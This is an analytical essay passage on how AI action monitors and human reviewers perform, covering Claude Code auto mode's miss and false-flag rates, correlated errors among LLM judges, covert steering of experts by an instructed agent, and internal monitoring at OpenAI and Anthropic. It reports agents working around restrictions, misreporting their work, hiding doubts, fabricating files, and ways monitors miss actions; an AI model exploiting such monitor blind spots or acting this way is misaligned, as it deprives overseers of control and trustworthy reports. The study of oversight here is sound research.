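Suppose the classifier checks 1,000,000 actions generated by Claude Code's users, and 100 are dangerous. With a 17% miss rate, the full pipeline catches 83. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which is about 4,000. So 83 of roughly 4,083 flags are correct, a precision of 2%. If 10,000 of the actions are dangerous instead, the same classifier has a precision of 68%.

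| Per 1,000,000 actions | 100 dangerous | 10,000 dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous actions caught | 83 | 8,300 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 17 | 1,700 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 4,000 | 3,960 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2% | 68% |

Both base rates are assumptions. To try others, let *b* be the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

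By auto mode's March figures, half its flags are correct when about one action in 210 is dangerous. When dangerous actions are rarer than that, most flags are wrong.

The number of false flags hardly changes between the two columns, because nearly all the actions are harmless in both. Precision rises only because more of the actions are dangerous, and the number of dangerous actions that get through rises from 17 to 1,700. If a company saw its monitor's precision jump from 2% to 68%, it would be more likely that its agents were taking dangerous actions much more often than that the monitor had improved.

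When dangerous actions are rare, catching more of them would improve precision very little. In the first column, even a classifier that caught every dangerous action would be right in only 2.4% of its flags. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from one harmless action in 250 to about one in 12,000.

The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic added the reasoning step. If 100 of a million actions were dangerous, the fast filter alone would catch about 93 of them but also block about 85,000 harmless actions. Adding the reasoning step would avoid about 81,000 of those false flags but miss about ten more dangerous actions. That tradeoff is sensible for ordinary coding but poor where a single miss could destroy something irreplaceable, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

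The number of flags doesn't show how many were correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included at least one denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if every action has a 0.4% chance of a false flag, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of containing one. The Gusto figure could arise even if no agent there had attempted anything dangerous. Someone would have to read a sample of the denied actions to find out how many were dangerous.

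### Different tests, different miss rates

Anthropic's tests in August 2026 gave lower miss rates than its test on real oversteps. In a study that also tested human reviewers, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, missing 11%. The researchers had chosen clearly dangerous commands, which probably raised fewer of the doubts about consent that caused most of the misses in March.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from tuning it to known attacks. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do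 unprompted.

In another outside test, Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. This perfect score reveals very little about the monitor, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. The test was more informative about Auto-review, the equivalent in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without Auto-review and 5.83% with it.

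Independent researchers got much worse results when they tested vaguer requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for maintenance work such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The requests made the user's goal clear but deliberately left some doubt about which things the agent could touch or how risky the work was. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode failed to stop 81% of the ones that went beyond what the answer key allowed.

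More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it examined, missing 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocking 31.9% of the permitted ones. As Ji and colleagues point out, the 70.3% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was fundamentally different. Still, nobody should quote either number as auto mode's overall miss rate.

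In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of three coding agents (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. The 30 actions it blocked were only slightly more likely to be forbidden than the full set of 76 (37% compared with 32%). The checkers in Codex and in Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, missed 93% and 80% of forbidden actions, respectively.

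### Rules that nobody had stated

Yang and colleagues then looked at why the checkers failed. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that wasn't in the user's request or in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files. The agent tried to delete a colleague's, and the checker approved the action.

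The missing rule explains most of the checkers' errors but doesn't fully excuse them, since a careful human assistant would probably have asked before deleting someone else's files. The researchers added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which part of the system, then resubmitted the same actions.

| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
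|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, without the usual trade-off, because the checkers now had information they previously lacked. The agents also behaved better when they repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated. None attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs, and Claude Code finished 94% of tasks correctly, up from 25%.

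The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits and misstate others, and Yang and colleagues did not test what happens then. Some errors remained even when the limits were stated. In one run, Codex's checker approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually commenting that the action was small or reversible.

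A stronger model did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. But Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. Reporting only the miss rate would have hidden both the refusals and the increase in wrongful blocks.

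Small tests like this one are also noisy. The classifier judged the same 24 actions by Claude Code three times and missed 13, then 10, then 16 of them. A company that ran this test once before an update and once after could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

### Two monitors that miss the same things

One response to a high miss rate is to add a second monitor and let an action through only if both approve. This helps much less if the two monitors tend to miss the same actions. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions and each monitor misses 10% of them. If the monitors' errors are independent, the second misses 10 of the 100 actions that got past the first, so the pair misses 1% of the total. But if the same actions are hard for both to judge, the second may miss almost all of those 100, leaving the pair's miss rate near 10%.

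In most real pairs of monitors, the errors are partly correlated. If each monitor misses a fraction *m* of the dangerous actions and the correlation between their errors is *ρ* (0 if the errors are independent, 1 if they are identical), both monitors miss a fraction *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*) of those actions.

Language models' errors are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend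 with a different measure. When two models are paired as monitors, this growing overlap cancels some of the benefit of using more accurate models.

Errors also overlap heavily among recent models that judge other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Two monitors with that correlation and a 10% miss rate would both miss about 6% of dangerous actions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. This is only an illustration, since monitors' errors may be more or less correlated than these judges' errors.

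Researchers often express the overlap as a number of effective votes. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* carries about as much information as *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent judges. The three judges above are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also tested a panel of ten judges built from smaller models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

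*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families did no better than about two independent votes. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and those people were divided on many of the questions, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, and the panel performed like nearly the same number of independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

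In Hossain and colleagues' tests, choosing a second monitor from another company made almost no difference to how independent its judgments were. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small one cut the correlation to 0.07, but small models make more errors of their own. On one dataset, a mixed panel of eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading judges alone. On another, which was harder for all the judges, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, against 68% for the leading three.

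A second monitor may help more if it examines different evidence from the first. Post Office investigators who checked one Horizon printout against another were repeating the same error, and two language models that read the same transcript could do the same. Anthropic argues that its classifier, which ignores the agent's reasoning, complements monitors that read the reasoning, because each could catch problems the other misses. This is plausible, but the error rates Anthropic has published for auto mode don't measure how often the two kinds of monitor make the same errors.

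### Judges that favour their relatives

Companies often have one model check another from the same family. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the actions of Claude Sonnet 5.5. If models are more lenient toward models from their own family, such a monitor could miss more violations than its results on models from other families suggest.

Goel and colleagues found signs of this leniency in 2025. Nine judges marked answers from many models without seeing the correct solutions. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

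Favouritism is hard to measure because a judge that prefers answers from its own model family may be right to do so. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. For instance, it compared how Qwen answers did with a Qwen judge and with judges from other families. In all four families tested, the related judge gave its own family's answers an extra 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of support. Sensitivity to answer order was a larger and more basic fault. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

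Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to reduce an AI judge's bias towards its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this with medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the author removed only about 8% of the bias. Models may favour text that resembles what they would have written. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could more easily predict the wording of related models, and that this predictability accounted statistically for much of the favouritism, though it may not be the cause.

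Other experiments found no consistent favouritism. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models. Eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three were close to neutral. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, used leading models to grade answers from those same models and found no strong sign that they went easier on their own families. This task is closer to monitoring than comparing two essays is, because the judge has to decide whether an answer is acceptable. A company therefore has to test the particular pair of models it plans to use to find out whether a related monitor will be lenient.

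Models can also be too lenient when they check work they have just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write software fixes and rate whether the fixes were correct. Models rated a working fix above a broken one about 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when they wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The leniency came from rating the work in the conversation that had produced it, so developers can largely avoid it by having the model rate the work in a new one.

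This fault is easy to miss in testing because the single-reply format did almost no harm when a model rated code written by another model. A company that tested its monitor on a fixed collection of other models' actions would get excellent results, and could then use the monitor in the arrangement where it performs worst.

### What a wrong flag costs

Auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, not much less than the 0.7% of claimants whom HMRC wrongly suspended in its pilot. But HMRC's errors left families without money, while a false flag from auto mode usually means one retry, and the agent generally finds another way to do the job. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents, uses a similar arrangement that undoes a blocked command and gives the agent the reason.

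A wrongly flagged agent can try again within seconds and has no living expenses or legal fees to cover. It also doesn't have to prove that the flag was wrong, a burden that ruined many people under Robodebt and Horizon. Because retrying is so easy, designers can tolerate a precision of 2%, which would be indefensible in a system that accused people of fraud. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so even if false flags are rare, they will happen many times a day across all users, mostly unnoticed.

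But retries also give a dangerous action another chance to get through. If each attempt had a separate 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three attempts would get at least one through about 43% of the time. Auto mode's limit of three denials in a row or twenty in a session guards against this.

False flags can also trigger this limit. An agent would collect twenty false flags in about 5,000 harmless actions at a rate of 0.4%, but in only about 63 at the 31.9% that Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous tasks. An engineer who leaves an agent working unattended overnight could find in the morning that it had stopped after an hour. That is irritating and sometimes expensive, but the engineer can usually clarify the request and start again.

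False flags do much more harm when they count against a person instead of an action, because they accumulate over many requests. A monitor accurate enough to delay a command can therefore be far too inaccurate to judge the person who gave it. A user who sends 1,000 harmless requests, each with a 0.4% chance of a false flag, has a 98% chance of receiving at least one. If a provider closed accounts after a single flag from such a monitor, it would eventually ban nearly all its most active customers.

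Trying somewhere else also doesn't always help a person who was wrongly rejected. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably rejected correctly because they were unsuited to the job. But those the models had misjudged would have gained little from applying elsewhere, because the next employer's model was likely to make the same mistake.

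## Experiments on human reviewers

After failures like these, people often propose that a person should check every decision. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that officials trusted Robodebt partly because uncertainty makes people uncomfortable and the system's output showed none. It recommends workplaces that value human judgement. This explanation doesn't fit the Commission's evidence well, because the compliance officer, lawyers and tribunal members who examined the averages did not trust them, and some of the officials who kept the scheme going had misled their colleagues. The remedy could still be right, and researchers have begun to test it by counting the errors human reviewers catch.

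### Rules that require a person

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 policy documents that set out how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen emphasise an official's discretion to depart from the machine's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

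Green argues that people mostly cannot do the checking that policies requiring human review expect of them, and that these policies also cause harm because the promise of a human reviewer makes a bad algorithm look safe enough to adopt. The restriction on fully automated decisions is also easy to get around. HMRC did so by having an employee make each child benefit suspension by hand.

His main example is a 2016 case, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The state's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness, so it required that judges see a list of concerns about the tool and use their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by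 changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may only accompany sentences judges would have reached anyway. By relying on discretion, the court avoided deciding whether the score was good enough to influence a prison term.

Human review also gives an organisation somebody to blame. After another wrongful arrest in Detroit based on facial recognition, the police chief faulted the investigation, though he admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Even a careful detective working from such matches would spend nearly all his time on innocent people.

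The second objection is harder to prove than the first, because it depends on what courts and legislatures would have done if nobody had offered them a human reviewer. *Loomis* supports Green, since the court relied heavily on judges' discretion. Other governments might have bought their algorithms even without a human reviewer, so a weak review rule may have made little difference to them.

### How officials handle a machine's advice

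Automation bias takes two forms. A person may fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or may follow the machine's advice despite contrary evidence. A reviewer of an AI monitor's flags could make both errors by assuming that unflagged sessions are clean and flagged sessions are not. Studies that Green cites found that the bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

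London police judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, although nobody had ordered them to follow the system. By contrast, judges in several US jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release a defendant, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In experiments with simulated cases, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk and less to the other factors a sentence should reflect.

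The court data call for some caution because a judge who detains somebody against the software's advice may have information the software lacks, and nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. The difference between Black and white defendants is much harder to excuse this way.

The best reply to Green is that much of what looks like human weakness may be a lack of independent evidence. This reply draws on an exception in his own evidence. When someone calls to report possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores the family, and staff then decide whether to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the program's errors. They could check the score against the call itself, just as HMRC's experienced staff could check the flight data against tax records.

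This reply supports some kinds of human review, but not a general rule requiring a person to be present, since Michigan withdrew 44% of the fraud findings that its investigators had worked on. Green still wants human oversight, but he would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed reviewers catch its mistakes. The agency would have to publish its justification and get it approved. Neither HMRC nor Michigan had such evidence.

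Such evidence may be hard to produce because of an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply it to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Automation takes over the routine cases and leaves people to deal with the failures, but people need routine cases to keep their skills, and they need to follow what the system is doing. As the automation improves, they get less practice and know less about the situation when something goes wrong. For example, a benefits officer learns which payrolls tend to be misleading by telephoning employers every day. If the officer sees only the cases that the software couldn't settle, the work is harder and the officer is less prepared for it.

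### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested human reviewers before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

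The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also published how often one caught what the other had missed, so readers can calculate how many commands were caught by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
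| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer after the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped in this experiment from 937 to 943. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too.

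Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more requests stopped it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. Fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure, and shorter shifts would not have fixed the rest, since testers early in a session still missed about five dangerous commands in six.

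The artificial setting may have made people seem like worse reviewers than they are. The testers had nothing to lose in an artificial codebase, and a developer might read more carefully when a command could delete a month of her own work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, so the experiment could instead have made them seem better than they are.

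The choice of commands matters more. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used clearly dangerous commands, which suit a classifier. Auto mode did far worse on tasks where the request left some limits unstated. A user often knows those limits, so people might do relatively well on the cases this experiment left out. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, even though a tester who refused everything would have had a perfect score.

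Data from real sessions also support the experiment's result, but less strongly. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, which are not typical.

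Auto mode replaced very little checking for many users, because they had already given up on manual review. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run.

### Commands and plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. This rate alone doesn't show that many of them click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users refuse 3%, presumably because they refuse many commands that are harmless but unwanted. The planted command is much better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known.

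When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject 39% of the plans, about thirteen times the rate for commands. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design or forgot to mention a requirement, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are better at catching danger in plans. Nobody has reported testing this by planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many users notice.

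In a hypothetical case, an engineer named Dev asks an agent to clear out old experiment files, which will take sixty commands. Each command contains a long file path, and by the fortieth he has stopped reading them. But the agent's plan is one sentence, "delete the experiment files for tickets 100 to 140", and when Dev reads it he remembers at once that tickets 120 to 125 belong to a colleague. He adds a limit excluding those tickets, and an automated monitor can then check all sixty commands against it. Yang and colleagues found that stating such limits reduced the share of forbidden actions that Claude Code's checker missed from 67% to 8%. Their limits were always complete, though, and Dev's might not be.

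This arrangement is weak because an agent can depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Someone or something has to compare the agent's actions with its plan, and the results from the 1,053 testers give little reason to assign that job to a person.

Government programs have a similar choice about where to use people. Robodebt's tribunal members could correct only one debt at a time. The official who objected to averaging in 2014 was reviewing the plan, so the government could have avoided all the debts based on averages by listening to him. He saw the fault, but his review failed because he could not stop the proposal.

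### Looking hard at the wrong thing

Reviewers can miss a fault even when they are working hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work contained a defect that produced no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They sometimes misread the evidence they had, and they came away believing they had checked enough.

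A company that measures oversight by time spent and tests run would rate these reviewers highly. These measures are easy to record, but they show only that the reviewer was active.

Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people also watch an agent more closely when a task is risky or complex, and less closely as they come to trust it. Several practitioners skip the agent's written reasoning because there is too much of it. One said that following it too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Watching less closely is sensible if the agent has earned the trust, but a run of undetected errors feels the same to the user as a run of good work.

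Expertise helps reviewers but reduces how much they finish. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, had 20 professionals think aloud while they used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked each one, so they completed less. The study can't show that delegating caused the errors, because it had only 20 participants and they decided for themselves how much to delegate. But it shows how an employer could go wrong by rewarding reviewers for the number of cases they close.

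The clearest evidence that a machine can improve human review comes from a task where the reviewer can see the facts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Security analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Part of the speed gain is almost automatic, because the agent put the most likely attacks at the front of the queue. Bono works for Microsoft, and the control group was easy to outperform. If accuracy here means the share of verdicts that were right, analysts without the agent were right at most about 56% of the time.

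Still, the agent's explanations contributed to the improvement, which complicates Green's argument. He cites several studies in which explanations failed to help people use an algorithm's predictions, or made them trust wrong ones. The results may differ because of what the reviewer can check. An analyst can inspect a link that the agent objects to, but a judge who is told why a defendant has a high risk score cannot check what the defendant will do over the next two years.

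### Choices settled by a coin flip

Explanations can also persuade people without their noticing. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment on 50 professionals who specialise in working out causes from data. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) introduces the experiment as a test of the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

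The participating analysts worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms and wanted to know whether to extend it to all its members or close it. To answer, the analysts had to make four choices on which competent people could differ. One was whether to measure a farm's productivity by harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. Another was whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight.

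For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it. The participants did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

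A coin flip decided whether each participant's agent favoured harvest per hectare or harvest per dollar. If the agents had had no influence, about the same share of both groups would have chosen harvest per hectare. Across the four choices, the gap between the groups averaged 72 percentage points. Participants took the side their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

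The agent usually stated its view first, so many participants had no opinion of their own. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But KIberblick reports that even when participants had already taken a side, 60% of them switched when the agent argued against it.

The agent also favoured one side in the final recommendation, which was whether to extend the service or close it. Its effect there was only 17 points, which could be chance in a study of this size. The earlier choices may have mattered more. In an unplanned analysis, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent may therefore be able to change people's conclusions just by influencing what they measure.

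Afterwards, 52% of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reasonably concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence. Signed statements that a person has reviewed a decision have the same weakness.

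Both options were defensible, so these participants were not making mistakes, and following the agent may even have been wise. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Analysts working without AI also took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those using the agent. Someone who has just watched an agent write better code than her own has some reason to trust its statistical choices.

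The experiment also instructed the agent to take a side, which made it more one-sided than usual. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. These limitations are unlikely to explain away a 72-point gap, but people might defer less in a field they know well.

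Covert steering works even when one option is plainly worse. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted an AI adviser about purchases or personal problems. Some advisers were neutral, and others had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of the people they had steered still called them helpful.

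Both experiments bear on how a company checks its AI monitor. If reviewers read the monitor's reasons for each flag and agree with 86% of the flags, the company might report a precision of 86%. In the farming study, choices made by coin flip drew that much agreement. Flags often have a right answer, so reviewers would probably defer less than the analysts did, but the company could measure how much they defer only by having some reviewers judge the same sessions without seeing the monitor's verdict.

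Adding more reviewers who use the same model wouldn't solve this. KIberblick reports that in a further check, an agent that wasn't told to take a side settled on the same five options in 91% of its runs. Ten analysts working separately with that agent could easily reach the same conclusion, which would look like ten independent confirmations.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who oversee AI agents gradually lose the abilities they need to do it. If they are right, a company's human review could become less reliable even if the company starts with excellent reviewers and changes nothing.

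In some studies, people who used AI heavily showed weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and fading skills. Developers describe reviewing an agent's output as babysitting, and experienced developers assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. In an early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions than people who wrote without one.

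This evidence is suggestive, but most of it doesn't directly test whether oversight erodes skill. Writing an essay is a different task from reviewing one, and lower brain connectivity while somebody uses a tool might mean only that she is doing less of the work at that moment. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment concerns attention within one session, which a night's sleep might restore. To show that oversight itself erodes skill, researchers would need to follow the same reviewers for months and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

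Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop, though it is conjecture. Tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and if a company trains its agents on those approvals, the agents learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers then look even less closely, and training on their approvals reinforces the habit in the next version. Each step is plausible, and the loop could develop without anyone intending it. A related worry is that agents could learn which faults reviewers rarely look for. Other researchers have found agents concealing failures, for example by fabricating files, but exploiting a particular reviewer's blind spots would also require learning what that reviewer tends to miss.

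Critics might answer that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Although this difference is real, people can adapt not only by trying harder but also by changing what they review, as the engineer did by checking one plan instead of sixty commands.

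Some of the proposed remedies would be worth adopting even if the fears about lost skill prove exaggerated. Reviewers could regularly do the underlying task without AI. Companies could have an agent's work approved only by people who don't benefit from the approval. Reviewers could also write down their own view before they see the AI's. The farming study suggests that this would help less than hoped, since most people who had taken a side still gave it up when the agent disagreed. But it would at least leave a record of the change.

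Mitchell and colleagues also recommend testing reviewers by planting errors in the material they review. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones. The same tests could settle the argument about skill, because a company that planted errors of equal difficulty every month would know within a year or two whether its reviewers were getting worse.

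## Operating records of AI monitors inside AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both have people review flags from the AI monitors that watch their internal agents, but neither has published a test of how many planted errors those people catch. Their published figures include how much the monitors read, how much they flag and how few flags reach a person. OpenAI's main figures date from March 2026 and Anthropic's from April to September. These figures describe monitors at work on real agents, which the experiments could not do.

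### A thousand escalations at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees use coding agents that can access some internal systems and read the code behind their own safeguards. Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, describes how a second model monitors these agents. It receives the full transcript, including the agent's reasoning and the result of each command, and judges whether the agent did what the user wanted and followed company rules. It assigns each transcript a severity within 30 minutes of the session's end and alerts safety and security staff to possible problems. Unlike auto mode, it can't block commands, because it reviews them after they have run. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before the agent acts.

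The monitor scanned tens of millions of transcripts in about five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert and went to a person, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. None triggered an alert of the highest severity. People saw about 46 transcripts a week, which is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 if "tens of millions" means between 10 and 100 million.

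That number depends heavily on where OpenAI set the threshold for a moderate alert. The company describes three kinds of misbehaviour as common, meaning less than 1% of traffic: working around restrictions, misreporting what the agent did, and hiding doubts from the user. Even at 0.1%, ten million transcripts would contain 10,000 cases, ten times as many as people saw. OpenAI could therefore change the number of escalations by moving the threshold, even if its agents behaved the same.

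OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported, along with others that employees had missed. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report what they notice, so a monitor could catch all of those cases and still miss most of the subtle ones. OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet estimate how often the monitor misses such cases in ordinary traffic. In one test, the monitor caught every agent that tried to sabotage a proposed code change, though OpenAI considers that test unrealistically easy.

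### From 100,000 flags to 50 at Anthropic

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), an Apollo Research report, combines these figures from documents that Anthropic published in August and September.

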